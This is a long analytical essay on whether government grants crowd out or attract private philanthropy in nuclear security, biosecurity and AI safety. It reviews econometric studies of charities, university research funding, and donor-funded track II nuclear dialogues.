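Heutel assumed that governments know more than donors because they make larger grants and so have more reason to investigate. That is reasonable when the donor is a household choosing between two homeless shelters, but much less convincing for nuclear security, where a few specialist foundations provide much of the private money. A programme officer who has funded an arms control group for fifteen years has read its reports, met its staff and probably knows which of them plan to leave. The official who approves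 the group's first government grant may have only a written application and a month to assess it. Heutel acknowledged that large foundations may know more than governments, in which case their gifts could attract government money.

For such a donor, the 60% and 20% in the Bayes' rule calculation must be the rates at which the agency funds good and poor groups that look the same to the donor. If the agency relies on publications and reputation, which the donor already knows, those two rates will be about equal, and the donor will learn nothing new from the agency's decision, however careful it was. The same applies to a second grant from an agency that mostly relied on the first agency's judgement.

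Specialists could still learn from an agency that has information they can't get. The Department of Energy can compare a design for a radiation sensor with classified data on how nuclear materials behave. An AI safety institute that tests unreleased models may know which research problems have become urgent and which a newer model has made obsolete. A foundation should pay more attention to funding decisions based on such information than to an official's opinion of a policy paper, which it can judge at least as well.

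Donors new to a field have the most to learn from a government's choice of grantees. A software entrepreneur who wants to reduce the risk of pandemics, a family foundation that has always funded schools, or a large donor whose staff specialise in something else may be unable to tell a good laboratory from one that only seems good. A selective public grant could save them a good deal of expert time. The Alignment Project, in which the UK AI Security Institute funds safety research together with private backers, could help such donors if its reviewers choose well. But newcomers could also copy specialists, such as Carnegie's group of nuclear funders, and donors who trust those specialists don't need a government's opinion as well.

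An award is evidence of quality only if good applicants are more likely to win it than poor ones, however low the success rate. If a programme funds 2% of good applicants and 2% of poor ones, a donor learns nothing about an applicant's quality from an award. If it funds 6% of good applicants and 1% of poor ones, an award raises a donor's confidence that the applicant is good from 20% to 60%. A rejection from that programme would lower it only to about 19%, so a donor would be wrong to dismiss the applicants who lost. Similarly, a group that loses its grant because the government closed a whole programme is probably no worse than before, and donors should not think less of it.

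A government grant could make donors less confident in some groups. A disarmament campaign exists partly to criticise governments, and its donors may suspect that a state would fund only the tamer campaigns. Suppose they believe that the state funds 10% of the campaigns they consider good and 30% of the others. A grant then reduces their confidence that a campaign is good from 20% to about 8%. In Heutel's formula, α′ is negative in this case, so the signal adds to crowding out. Donors who care about a think tank's independence could react in the same way, even if they think highly of its research.

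Even if a government grant makes a group look good, it can put donors off if they conclude that the group no longer needs them. A specialist foundation is especially likely to react this way because it was already confident in the group, so the grant mainly changes its estimate of what the next dollar would buy. If a group that needs $3 million a year wins $2.5 million from the state, the foundation may reasonably offer its money to a group that has nothing. A new donor who sees the same announcement may give to the winner for the first time. The grant could therefore change who supports the group without changing total donations by much. A group can limit the loss of donors by stating plainly what the public money doesn't cover.

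The argument about fixed costs applies to fewer projects in these fields than the argument about signals. It applies to parts of biosecurity and AI safety, where a secure laboratory or a large computing cluster could cost more than any interested donor would pay, and half of one is of little use. A nuclear policy institute pays for salaries, travel and an office, and it can do half as much work with half as much money. When a nuclear project does need several funders at once, the large funders are few enough to agree on a joint plan directly, as the members of Carnegie's group have done.

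## The case that donors and governments pay for different things

The case for donors staying in a field to fund what the state won't depends on the overlap share, the fraction of government spending in the field that buys what donors would otherwise buy. Suppose donors give $40 million a year to a field and the government starts a $100 million programme. If the overlap share is 5%, only $5 million of the new money buys what donors would have bought. On the earlier assumption that the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to total funding, that dollar then does 11% less good than before. If the overlap share is 100%, it does 71% less.

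Even a tiny overlap can matter when the public budget is very large. If a government spends $10 billion and 1% of it overlaps with what donors fund, that is $100 million, two and a half times what these donors give. So a donor can't settle the question by pointing out that most public money goes to other things.

### What biosecurity money buys

The estimate that foundations give about $1 billion a year to biosecurity includes a breakdown by type of work. Its author estimated what each of more than 100 foundations spends on biosecurity, then divided each large funder's total equally among the areas it lists as priorities.

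| Area | Private funding per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid vaccine development | $309 million | 30% |
| Disease surveillance | $205 million | 20% |
| Research on how pathogens cause disease | $197 million | 19% |
| Drugs and other treatments | $142 million | 14% |
| Drug-resistant infections | $114 million | 11% |
| Work aimed at the very worst pandemics | $38 million | 4% |
| Everything else | $31 million | 3% |

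These figures correct an error that a reader found in the spreadsheet. The author had not divided each funder's money by its number of priorities, which gave too much weight to foundations with many priorities. The correction raised the vaccine figure from $261 million and lowered the pathogen research figure from $243 million. It hardly changed the overall picture, since the three largest areas get 69% of the money instead of 71%.

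Another reader found a bigger mistake in the government figures. The author had put US spending at about $88 billion a year, roughly 90% of what all governments spend, but that was a request for five years of funding. A better figure, which includes military programmes, is $24.3 billion for 2023. That is about a quarter of the author's worldwide total of $100 billion, though the author now thinks the true total could be $50 billion or less. The author also withdrew the claim that changing US policy was the clearest way to move large sums into biosecurity.

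A donor who worries mainly about engineered pandemics will care most about the $38 million, which pays for things like better protective equipment, ultraviolet lamps that kill germs in the air, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. About $30 million of it comes from Coefficient Giving. The author counted everything from four funders that focus on the worst pandemics and nothing from the Wellcome Trust or the Gates Foundation, so the figure can't show that the big health funders ignore this work. One commenter objected that vaccine research and stronger health systems also reduce the risk of the worst pandemics. The author replied that they would help less against an unusually fast and deadly outbreak, where prevention matters more.

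The overlap share can differ greatly between two donors in the same field. A foundation that funds vaccine research has to ask what its money adds to the $6.7 billion that US health agencies received in 2025 for vaccines and other medical supplies. A donor who funds DNA screening has much less reason to ask this, because hardly any of that $6.7 billion would have gone to screening.

### Why spending on arsenals doesn't count

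In nuclear security, the misleading total is spending on the weapons themselves. *Premeditated* (2026), the full report from the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), breaks down the $119 billion figure. The American part combines $20 billion for work on warheads with $49.2 billion that the Department of War requested for modernisation, including the Sentinel missile, the B-21 bomber and the Columbia-class submarine. Some other countries' figures are much rougher. For China, ICAN assumed that 4% of military spending goes to nuclear weapons.

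Anyone who counts this money as spending on nuclear risk reduction has to argue that it makes nuclear war less likely or less destructive. There is a serious argument for some of it, because a submarine that can survive a surprise attack gives an enemy less reason to launch one. But a rival may see new weapons as a threat and build more of its own, which leaves both countries less safe. Additional spending could therefore reduce the risk or increase it, depending on what it buys and how others react. ICAN believes that the weapons provide no protection at all. A total that includes both the submarines and the grants to people who want to scrap them combines spending with opposing aims.

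Corporate lobbying is a more useful comparison for donors who fund advocacy. ICAN found that companies in the nuclear weapons business spent $134 million on lobbying in the United States in 2025, nearly three times what philanthropists gave to the nuclear field in an average year. Much of that lobbying must have concerned other products, since nuclear weapons brought in less than 1% of revenue at both Boeing and Airbus. Still, no government agency pays anyone to argue against the Sentinel missile in Congress, so probably only donors will fund that work.

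### Talks between rivals

The US government paid for the American side of a long series of unofficial nuclear talks with China, although unofficial diplomacy is often given as an example of work that only donors will fund. From 2004 to 2019, experts from the two countries met 22 times in Beijing and Hawaii. Serving officials and military officers also attended in a private capacity, which makes this "track 1.5" diplomacy, halfway between official talks and fully unofficial "track II" talks. For most of that time, the two governments had almost no official dialogue on nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) spent about $5 million on the American side over the 15 years, according to Brad Roberts (2020) in *Taking Stock*, a collection of papers from a US weapons laboratory. That is about $230,000 a meeting.

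So an agency was willing to fund this work for a long time. The State Department also sponsored a US–China conference on arms control from 1998 to 2016. But DTRA ended its support in 2019, after Chinese participation had declined and American officials had grown frustrated that China wouldn't agree to official talks. In 2021, DTRA was still sponsoring talks with allies such as Japan, Australia and South Korea, with a focus on countering Chinese influence.

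Donors later paid for what the agency had dropped. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* lists a $200,000 grant for US–China nuclear dialogues organised by Pacific Forum and a Chinese partner. Pacific Forum had also run many of the DTRA meetings. Dawn's *US, China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years, eyeing Taiwan* (2024) reports that the talks resumed in Shanghai in March 2024. Chinese delegates told the Americans there that China would not resort to nuclear threats over Taiwan. The Americans could not verify this, but they would have found it hard to ask about it anywhere else.

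In this case public and private money bought nearly the same thing at different times. The donors' advantage was that they could pay for talks with a rival after the government had lost patience. Officials have good reasons to stop, because when relations deteriorate, as NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out, talking to the other side can become politically costly. Unofficial talks can continue in such periods. NTI co-hosted one on the security of nuclear materials near Beijing in July 2026, when official engagement on the subject had broken down. Private funders also supported contacts between former American and Iranian officials for over a decade before the 2015 nuclear agreement, according to Inside Philanthropy's *It’s the Most Dangerous Crisis in the World. Who's Paying Attention?*

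Founders Pledge describes one occasion when such contacts may have mattered a great deal. In the summer of 2020, parts of the Chinese military apparently believed that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. A former American policymaker told Founders Pledge that Chinese officials raised this fear in unofficial and semi-official dialogues, and that it reached the Pentagon, whose leaders called their counterparts to reassure them. This account comes from one anonymous person, and the Pentagon might have learned of the fear some other way. But if the account is right, a few meetings were worth far more than their cost of $100,000 to $300,000 each.

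### Who pays for criticism of nuclear policy

Governments have an obvious reason not to fund their critics. The most detailed evidence on how this affects nuclear policy comes from Egeland and Pelopidas (2022), in *No such thing as a free donation?* They took the top 40 think tanks in foreign policy and the top 40 in defence from a University of Pennsylvania index, which gave 53 in total because many appeared on both lists. They excluded seven that disclosed too little about their donors and one that works mainly on corruption. They then searched the other 45's donor lists and annual reports for money from companies that make or maintain nuclear weapons and from 39 states that base their security on nuclear deterrence.

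They report that all 45 had such funding. Governments gave to 91% of the think tanks, companies to 58%, and both to 56%. (Those percentages account for only 42 of the 45. The other three may be among the nine that were part of a government or formally linked to one.)

Few large think tanks could have passed that test, because the 39 states include every NATO member at the time and any donation counted, even a small one from the Dutch foreign ministry for work on another subject. Some of the sums were substantial, though. The Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington disclosed between $1.6 million and $3.6 million from 11 weapons companies in one year.

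The interviews are more informative. Egeland and Pelopidas spoke to nine current or former think tank staff and four people who managed grants: two for governments, one for a weapons company and one for a foundation. Direct censorship seemed to be rare, but one researcher's project was cancelled, reportedly under pressure from its main funder. Another interviewee had worked at a think tank that closed after a government withdrew its funding, which the interviewee attributed to the think tank's critical work on deterrence. Self-censorship was much more common. All but one or two of the analysts admitted to it, and one said it happened "all the time". A former grant manager at a foreign ministry said recipients knew they might lose future funding if they were very disloyal.

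Egeland and Pelopidas think the biggest effect comes earlier, when funders choose whom to support. An analyst who believes in deterrence doesn't need to self-censor, and is more likely to get a grant and stay in the field. The same former grant manager said the ministry had promoted cautious, step-by-step arms control and tried to avoid work on the treaty banning nuclear weapons. If governments choose grantees this way, their money could narrow the debate without changing anyone's mind.

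The study makes this plausible but can't show how large the effect is. Thirteen interviews are too few to establish how common self-censorship is, and the researchers found some interviewees through others, who may have suggested people with similar complaints. The researchers didn't measure what the think tanks published, and they had no comparison group because every think tank in the sample took the money. ICAN's researchers had a similar problem in an earlier study of twelve think tanks, and wrote in Responsible Statecraft (2021) that they didn't know how the funding had influenced the work. In *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, a shorter essay on their study, Egeland and Pelopidas write that they value the work of many of these think tanks and that close ties to governments can sometimes improve research.

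The study also left out the influence of donors who want to abolish nuclear weapons, so it is not evidence that analysts would be freer if foundations paid them.

### Why the source of the money matters in policy work

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argues that money is "less fungible in policy work", meaning that a dollar from one source can't simply replace a dollar from another, because a policy group's funders affect whether people listen to it. A conservative group benefits from funders whom people recognise as conservative, and a group working on European policy benefits from European funders.

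Coefficient Giving's reasoning about private donors also applies to governments. If a defence ministry pays for a report that finds its new missile essential, critics will ask who paid for it, although a ministry-funded report that finds the missile unnecessary may be very persuasive. A foundation grant could therefore be worth more to the group than a government grant of the same size, even if the group would spend both on the same salaries.

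This can also cause crowding in without any signal of quality. Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from any single source, such as Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's largest funding partner. If a group will accept at most half of its budget from Good Ventures, each dollar from somebody else makes room for another dollar from Good Ventures. With a limit of one third, each outside dollar makes room for 50 cents. A government grant could have the same effect if the limit was what held the large donor back and the group can take public money without damaging its reputation.

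For these and other reasons, Coefficient Giving estimates that the grants it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last grants Good Ventures makes in AI safety, though the estimate comes from an article meant to recruit donors. The basic argument for outside funding is more convincing than the number, because grantees who rely on one funder lose some of their independence, even if that funder means well.

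### Early research and support for people

Agencies may also avoid research whose results could embarrass them. Egeland and Pelopidas cite historical work on nuclear winter, the severe cooling that could follow a nuclear war if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. In the 1980s, NATO administrators agreed to stall funding for studies of it and took it off their list of subjects worth sponsoring. Scientists hadn't settled the question, so more research would have been useful then.

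Some early research is too speculative for a government agency to fund, but the division of labour between donors and governments can shift quickly. Coefficient Giving supported Redwood Research, a nonprofit that did pioneering work on keeping safety measures effective even if an AI model tries to get around them. The UK AI Security Institute now works on this too. This kind of success raises the overlap share, so a donor who stayed because the government wasn't interested should reconsider once it is.

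Donors can also support people before there is an obvious job or project for them. Coefficient Giving has paid for scholarships, for researchers to change careers, and for courses and mentoring in AI safety. Some people who took those courses now work at the UK institute, so private money helped train government staff. This sort of funding adds to public programmes, since an agency can't spend a larger budget well if it has nobody to hire.

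But private money can also be slow or inflexible. Toma argues that small, restricted grants, which foundations often make, don't leave room for new approaches the way large multi-year commitments do. Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to expand its funding for technical AI safety, and is glad that a smaller independent fund was already supporting some of that work. The NonProfit Times' *Philanthropy Can Not Fill Gaps Left By Federal Attacks On NPOs* (2026) reports that most leaders surveyed thought foundations had not responded very effectively when the US government attacked parts of the nonprofit sector.

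### Donors steer their grantees too

Much of what Egeland and Pelopidas found about governments would apply to any funder with strong views. A foundation also chooses whom to support, and its grantees know they will have to apply again. A grant manager they interviewed at a progressive foundation described the funding of nuclear analysis as a struggle between supporters and opponents of nuclear weapons. Large foundations can also be timid, because many don't want to look partisan. An analyst who depends on one such foundation may be no freer than one who depends on a ministry.

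The problem is worse if a field has only a few private donors who think alike, because whatever they all overlook gets no private money and perhaps no state money either. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it and Good Ventures provide a large share of private funding for AI safety and probably have blind spots. It also says that Good Ventures turns down some outstanding opportunities, and that some conservative policy groups may not suit Good Ventures. A new donor with different views could therefore do more good than more money from the existing ones.

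Some government money does support independent work. The European Research Council, a public body, paid for Egeland and Pelopidas's study of how governments influence research. Their definition of suspect funding excluded research councils, and that seems right, since a council that relies on expert reviewers has less reason to protect a defence policy than the ministry in charge of it. Ministries sometimes support outside analysis as well. European Leadership Network's *Current Funders* lists the German, Norwegian and British foreign ministries next to Carnegie Corporation of New York and the Rockefeller Brothers Fund. A donor list doesn't show how freely the network's analysts write, but several funders with different interests give it some protection against losing any one of them. (One of Egeland and Pelopidas's interviewees disagreed, and thought that having to please many donors led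 to bland reports.)

Finally, work that only donors will fund may not be worth funding. Governments sometimes refuse to pay for a project because it threatens their interests or because it is unlikely to achieve anything. According to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, numerous donor-funded projects on nuclear risk have had minimal impact on the policies of nuclear-armed states. Results in this field are hard to measure, though, and a dialogue that helps to prevent one war could justify decades of meetings. Even so, a donor who keeps funding a project because nobody else does also needs a reason to think it works.

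## How donors respond when governments fund charities and research

Published estimates of the crowd-out rate for charities range from below zero to above 100%. One reason is that an event such as a natural disaster (NBER's example) can raise public and private funding together.

Crowding out can look like crowding in when a common cause, such as a disaster, raises both government funding and donations. Suppose a flood leads a government to give a relief charity an extra $100 and makes donors want to give it an extra $80. If the true crowd-out rate is 50%, donors hold back $50 because of the grant, so gifts rise by $30. A researcher who looked only at the totals would conclude that each public dollar had attracted 30 cents in donations, when it had driven out 50 cents. A pandemic could have the same effect in biosecurity.

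Common causes of government grants and private donations are often harder to spot than a flood. Payne (1998) pointed out in *Does the government crowd-out private donations?* that the people who give to charities also elect the officials who approve grants to them. If voters come to care more about homelessness, shelters may get more of both kinds of money. The bias can also go the other way, as in the 2000s, when nuclear organisations turned to governments after losing private funders.

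Many researchers address this with an instrument, as Heutel did with benefit payments. They divide the fall in gifts associated with the instrument by the associated rise in grants. If charities in some states get $100 more in grants only because of who represents them in Congress, and receive $50 less in gifts as a result, the crowd-out rate is 50%.

This method becomes unreliable when the instrument barely affects grants, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error. If the instrument raises grants by only 2, an unrelated difference of 1 in gifts moves the estimated rate by 50 percentage points. Economists measure the instrument's strength with the F-statistic, and usually want it above 10.

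### Charities that stop asking

Payne found no crowding out when she compared grants with gifts directly, but estimated a rate of about 50% when she used the total that governments paid to individuals in each state as an instrument. Heutel later used a closely related instrument on a different sample and found crowding in, so even similar methods can produce opposite results.

A charity that receives a government grant may spend less on fundraising, and gifts will then fall even if no donor has noticed the grant. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, tried to separate this effect from donors' own response to the grant. They used the tax returns of 8,062 American charities from 1985 to 2002, most of which provided social services such as housing, food or help for families. They based their instruments on how long each state's members of Congress had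 served, since senior members may have more influence over where federal money goes.

In a simple comparison, each extra dollar of grants was associated with 2.5 cents more in gifts. When estimated with the instruments, each extra dollar reduced gifts by about 76 cents. Andreoni and Payne also estimated that a $1,000 grant led the average charity to spend $141 less on fundraising, and that each dollar of fundraising brought in about $5.64. The cut in fundraising would therefore have reduced gifts by about $800. Since gifts fell by only $757, the grant would have raised gifts by roughly $40 if the charity had kept fundraising as before. Including the $141 saved on fundraising, the charity ended up $384 better off.

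Charities may pass up more than $5 in gifts to save $1 on fundraising because many managers see it as a distraction from their real work, and some stop once they have met the year's target. Rating sites also mark charities down for spending a lot on fundraising.

If crowding out happens mostly because charities fundraise less after receiving a grant, a government can prevent much of it by requiring grantees to keep up their fundraising or to match part of the grant with new gifts. Such a rule would achieve little if donors were withdrawing because they thought the state had taken over. Similarly, a foundation's grants to a think tank will fall if the think tank wins a government contract and stops sending proposals, even if nobody at the foundation has decided that the work matters less.

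The 76% figure is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 134%, and the F-statistic for the instruments is only 7.1. The instruments also work in a surprising direction, because charities received less money when their state's representatives were more senior. Andreoni and Payne suggest that senior members may direct money to individuals or government programmes instead of charities. That is possible, but it differs from the reasoning that made seniority a natural instrument.

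Andreoni and Payne's crowd-out rate also varies with the charities included. Leaving out those that deal with crime and legal matters lowers the rate to 55%. Adding environmental charities raises it to 126%, and adding youth charities raises it to 124%. Andreoni and Payne excluded both groups from their main sample because they pulled the results to an extreme. None of these rates is statistically significantly different from the main one, mostly because they are all imprecise. The lower rate without crime charities suggests heavy crowding out in that group, but Heutel found unusually strong crowding in for the same group, using tax returns from some of the same years.

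### Which donors gave less

*Crowding Oot* (Andreoni and Payne 2013) is the most useful charity study for anyone interested in foundations because it uses Canadian tax returns, which list foundation grants separately from individuals' gifts. American returns combine the two. The main analysis covers about 12,200 social welfare and community charities between 1994 and 2008. Its instruments are again political, such as how long a province's members of the federal parliament had served and whether their party also governed the province.

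Total private giving fell by 83 to 98 cents for each extra dollar of grants, depending on the instrumental variables used. Andreoni and Payne divided the fall among three sources: tax-receipted gifts (mostly from individuals), events such as galas, and foundations and other charities. They concluded that individuals would have given 24 to 41 cents more per dollar of grants if charities had kept up their fundraising. Foundations and other charities gave less. Andreoni and Payne argue that a grant signals quality to individuals but not to foundations, which are already well informed and see that their money is less needed.

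The result for individuals depends heavily on how much charities cut fundraising, which is uncertain. Andreoni and Payne estimated the cut with four sets of instruments and got results from 2 to 22 cents per dollar of grants. When they divided up the fall in giving, they always used 22 cents because it was the most statistically significant estimate, though it was not significant at the 5% level. The last column below instead combines each estimate of the fall in giving with the fundraising estimate from the same instruments. All figures are changes in cents per extra dollar of grants.

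| Source of private money | Total change | Change if fundraising had stayed the same, as published | The same, with matching instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts with a tax receipt | −19 to −36 | +24 to +41 | −14 to +31 |
| Fundraising events | −27 to −55 | −22 to +6 | −52 to +6 |
| Foundations and other charities | −15 to −30 | −14 to −1 | −15 to −10 |

With matching instruments, it is no longer clear whether grants led individuals to give more. This fits an earlier version of the study, *Crowding-Out Charitable Contributions in Canada* (2011), which covered about half as many charities and found that grants left individual giving largely unchanged. Foundations and other charities gave about 10 to 15 cents less for each dollar of grants, even after allowing for the cut in fundraising, and this result becomes steadier with matching instruments.

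Most of that money probably went to other charities, since a foundation has already set it aside for giving. Andreoni and Payne therefore conclude that at most two-thirds of the gifts lost by the charities with grants were lost to the charitable sector. If the crowd-out rate is 98% for an individual charity, it would then be at most about 65% for the sector.

A newer Canadian study, *Crowding Out of Private Contributions by Government Funding* (Devlin and Planatscher, 2025), reached a very different result. It covered 96,849 charities from 2003 to 2017, including religious, educational and health charities, and compared those that serve Indigenous peoples with all the others. Each dollar of government money reduced gifts to the Indigenous-serving charities by 7 cents and had no effect, on average, on gifts to the rest. Among the rest, the effect varied by type of charity. Federal money increased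 gifts to education charities by 18 cents per dollar, while government money reduced gifts to religious charities by 37 cents per dollar.

The wider range of charities must explain part of the contrast with Andreoni and Payne's 83% to 98%, but the instruments probably matter more. Devlin and Planatscher used the total government funding that each charity had received in earlier years as their instrument. A charity that has won many grants is likely to be well run or well known, which also attracts donors. Andreoni and Payne allowed for permanent differences between charities by following each one over time, whereas Devlin and Planatscher controlled only for broad features such as size, type and province. Their results with the instrument were very close to those from a simple comparison, which could mean that there was little bias to remove or that the instrument didn't remove it. When they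 instead used an instrument based on each charity's rank in government funding, the estimate for Indigenous-serving charities relative to the others held up, but the estimate for the others changed.

### Near misses in a British grant programme

Another way to deal with common causes is to compare charities that barely won a grant with charities that barely missed one. Andreoni, Payne and Smith did this in *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?* (2014), using 5,071 applications to a programme financed by the UK National Lottery. The programme gave grants of about £60,000 or more, mainly for new projects such as a volunteer bureau or a bigger advice centre. About 61% of applicants succeeded.

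Assessors scored each application on seven criteria, including the project's budget and how well it met a need. A committee then chose the winners but didn't follow the scores strictly, so at many meetings some losing applications had higher scores than some winning ones. Andreoni and colleagues looked separately at applications that scored between the lowest winner and the highest loser at the same meeting. For these, the decision probably depended on things like the balance of regions or causes. They also checked that winners and losers had been growing at similar rates beforehand.

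The total income of charities that won grants rose by just over 20% on average compared with that of unsuccessful applicants, in both the full sample and the near misses, which rules out complete crowding out. The gains were concentrated among charities with incomes below £1 million a year. Income rose by about 50% at charities with £10,000 to £100,000 a year and by about 20% at those with £100,000 to £1 million. Larger charities showed no clear effect, but a typical grant was tiny compared with the income of the largest ones, so it would have been hard to detect a rise in their income even if it equalled the full grant.

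The estimates per pound are more useful for judging crowding in. Over five years, each £1 of grant raised a small charity's total income by £1.01 in the full sample and by 97p among the near misses, so the crowd-out rate was close to zero. For medium-sized charities, the gain was £1.64 in the full sample, which would mean strong crowding in, but only £1.11 among the near misses. Neither figure differs significantly from £1 at the usual threshold. After three years the near-miss figure was 48p, so a donor shouldn't rely much on any one of these numbers.

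This design is stronger than the political instruments because it compares charities that applied for the same grant at the same time. But it answers a slightly different question, because it measures total income rather than private gifts, and lottery players rather than taxpayers paid for the grants. Total income includes money from other public bodies and from sales, so private gifts could have fallen while other income rose. And if a donor moved £10,000 from a losing charity to a winner, the gap between their incomes would grow by £20,000 even though their combined income had not changed.

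The grants also differed from those in the American and Canadian studies. A grant for a new project gives a charity something new to raise money for, whereas a grant towards its ordinary budget mostly removes the need to ask donors. The winners had also passed a detailed assessment, which might have reassured other funders. Given these differences, the British and North American results could well both be right.

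### Why laboratory games find more crowding out

Laboratory experiments can rule out common causes because researchers decide who gets what. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* describes an early example. In one version of the game, a student starts with $18 and an anonymous partner with $2. In the other, they start with $15 and $5, as if the state had taxed the student $3 and given it to the partner. The student then decides how much to give the partner. A student who cares only about the final amounts, and would give at least $3 in the first version, should give exactly $3 less in the second.

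Students in such games reduce their gifts by less than the full amount of the tax. De Wit and Bekkers (2017), in *Government support and charitable donations*, combined the results of earlier studies and found that, on average, an extra $1 of government support reduced gifts by 64 cents in experiments and increased them by 6 cents in studies of real charities and donors. In about two-thirds of all the estimates, gifts fell when government support rose. The average for experiments has a fairly narrow confidence interval of 58 to 70 cents, according to de Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking in *Crowding-out or crowding-in*.

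Information probably explains much of the gap. Everyone in a laboratory game knows how much the "government" has contributed, and there are usually few other donors. Outside the laboratory, most donors don't know how much public money a charity receives, so they can hardly adjust their giving to offset it. An American study of state lotteries that fund education is consistent with this explanation. IZA World of Labor reports that education-related donations fell by 8% in states that introduced such lotteries, and that heavier advertising of where the money went explains part of the fall.

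The two averages describe different situations. The 64 cents is roughly how donors respond when they know about a public contribution and have just paid for it. The 6 cents is an average over donors who mostly don't know about the contribution or that they helped pay for it, and it is probably pushed upwards by factors that affect both public funding and donations.

Lu (2016), in *The Philanthropic Consequence of Government Grants to Nonprofit Organizations*, combined 637 estimates from 60 studies and also found almost no correlation between government grants and private donations. This result can be consistent with crowd-out rates of 75% or more, because averaging many studies doesn't remove a bias that most of them share. Suppose 50 studies ignore factors that affect both grants and donations, and find crowding in of 10 cents per dollar of grants, while ten correct for those factors and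 find crowding out of 70 cents. The average is a fall of about 3 cents, which is close to zero and far from what either group found. Lu found that results do vary with whether a study corrected for this problem, as well as with the type of charity and whether researchers followed the same charities over time.

The corrected studies also disagree with one another, so they shouldn't replace the average. Heutel's corrected estimate is positive, while Andreoni and Payne's are strongly negative, and many of the instruments are weak. Gayle (2024), in *The extent to which government grants to nonprofit organizations crowd-out or crowd-in*, still calls the debate unresolved. De Wit and colleagues argue that looking for a single crowd-out rate isn't very useful because the effect varies so much between settings.

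De Wit and Bekkers found that studies of grants to organisations were less likely to find crowding out than studies of direct government spending. This difference matters a great deal for nuclear security, because most of the Department of Energy's nonproliferation money goes directly to its own programmes. The charity studies nearly all concern grants, so they are a better guide to what happens when a ministry funds a think tank than to what happens when a government sends its own experts to remove uranium.

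### University research

Biosecurity and AI safety depend heavily on university research, where the evidence leans towards crowding in. Blume-Kohout, Kumar and Sood, in *Federal Life Sciences Funding and University R&D*, estimated that each extra dollar of federal money for the life sciences brought American universities 33 cents from other sources. In a later version of the study, the estimate was 26 cents. The increase was larger at lower-ranked universities and those that had received less funding in the past, as the signalling theory predicts.

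These figures overstate donors' response because the other sources included state and local governments. Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman (2016), in *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding*, separated the sources. They followed 3,460 science fields at 266 universities from 2010 to 2014, counting the same field at different universities separately. When federal funding rose by 1%, funding from nonprofits rose by 0.411%, from industry by 0.468% and from state and local governments by 0.217%.

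A percentage like this can make the effect sound larger than it is, because nonprofits start from a much smaller base. In the life sciences at public universities, the average field had about $22 million in federal funding and $2.4 million from nonprofits. A 1% increase in federal funding, or about $224,000, was associated with a 0.533% increase in nonprofit funding, or $12,800. That is about 6 cents per extra federal dollar, compared with about 8 cents at private universities. Nonprofits were already giving around 11 cents for every federal dollar in the public universities' life sciences, so their share of the total would shrink as federal funding grew.

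The federal money may not have caused even those few cents. A department that hires a brilliant virologist will probably attract more money from every source, and so will a subject that suddenly becomes fashionable. Lanahan and colleagues used earlier funding levels as instruments and controlled for permanent differences between departments, but neither step removes the effect of a common cause that appears partway through the period. They say they don't claim to have shown causation. Their instruments also failed a standard test of validity, though that test is unreliable with so many instruments.

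A more technical problem is that first grants from nonprofits could have a very large influence on the result. In 30% of the observations, the department received nothing from nonprofits. Lanahan and colleagues worked with logarithms, and zero has no logarithm, so they treated zero as $1. A department that went from nothing to $100,000 then counts as an increase of 11.5 on the logarithmic scale, compared with 0.7 for one that went from $100,000 to $200,000.

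Lanahan and colleagues found no reliable overall effect in mathematics and computer science, the closest category to AI safety. But among the best-funded quarter of departments, nonprofit money rose by 1.06% for each 1% increase in federal money, the highest figure for nonprofits in the study. Donors may like to add to strong departments with secure federal funding. Growing excitement about machine learning in those years could also have brought both kinds of money to the same few departments.

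Studies of research funding still suggest that nonprofits are unlikely to cut their support for university research sharply when government funding rises. One reason may be that a federal grant seldom pays for everything a laboratory could usefully do. A foundation can fund an extra student, an instrument or a riskier experiment on a project whose basic costs the government already covers. A small charity whose grant pays for the one service it provides has much less room for such additions.

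### Foundations as donors

Very little of this evidence is about foundations, although they provide much of the private money for reducing catastrophic risks. The Canadian study comes closest. If its estimates applied to nuclear security, an extra $10 million in government grants to nuclear nonprofits would lead foundations to choose to give those groups $1 million to $1.5 million less. The total drop would be $1.5 million to $3 million, because the groups would also send foundations fewer proposals. Some of that money would go to other nuclear groups, so the field would lose less than this.

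There are good reasons to doubt that the estimates carry over. Andreoni and Payne excluded charities that operated only nationwide and those with the highest revenues, which are the kinds that most resemble a large policy institute. The average charity in their sample received about $14,000 a year from foundations and other charities combined, while the twenty nuclear grants that Carnegie announced in 2026 averaged $410,000. A foundation making a grant of that size will look closely at the recipient's other income. It could therefore respond more strongly to public money than the Canadian funders did, or negotiate with the recipient over what its grant should cover.

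Like the students in a laboratory game, large foundations are few and know what the others have given. But the tax in the game makes the students poorer. De Wit and colleagues point out that foundations are often exempt from tax, so a public programme usually costs them nothing. They care instead about the overlap share.

Foundations that do withdraw are likely to move their money to other causes, and some evidence suggests that donors in general do the same. In a comparison of 19 countries described in IZA World of Labor, higher public spending on core welfare services went with more private giving to other fields. De Wit and colleagues cite similar findings that extensive welfare states change which causes people support without reducing the total they give. Countries differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence of cause and effect.

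Foundation grants may also influence other donors more than government grants do. *Does Foundation Giving Stimulate or Suppress Private Giving?* matched Canadian social welfare and community charities with the foundations that funded them, and found that each extra dollar from a foundation brought in about three dollars of private gifts. That is ten times Heutel's highest main estimate for government grants, and so large that foundations and private donors may simply have been responding to the same successful charities. But even if only a tenth of the effect were real, a foundation that left a field would reduce private gifts by about 30 cents for every dollar it withdrew.

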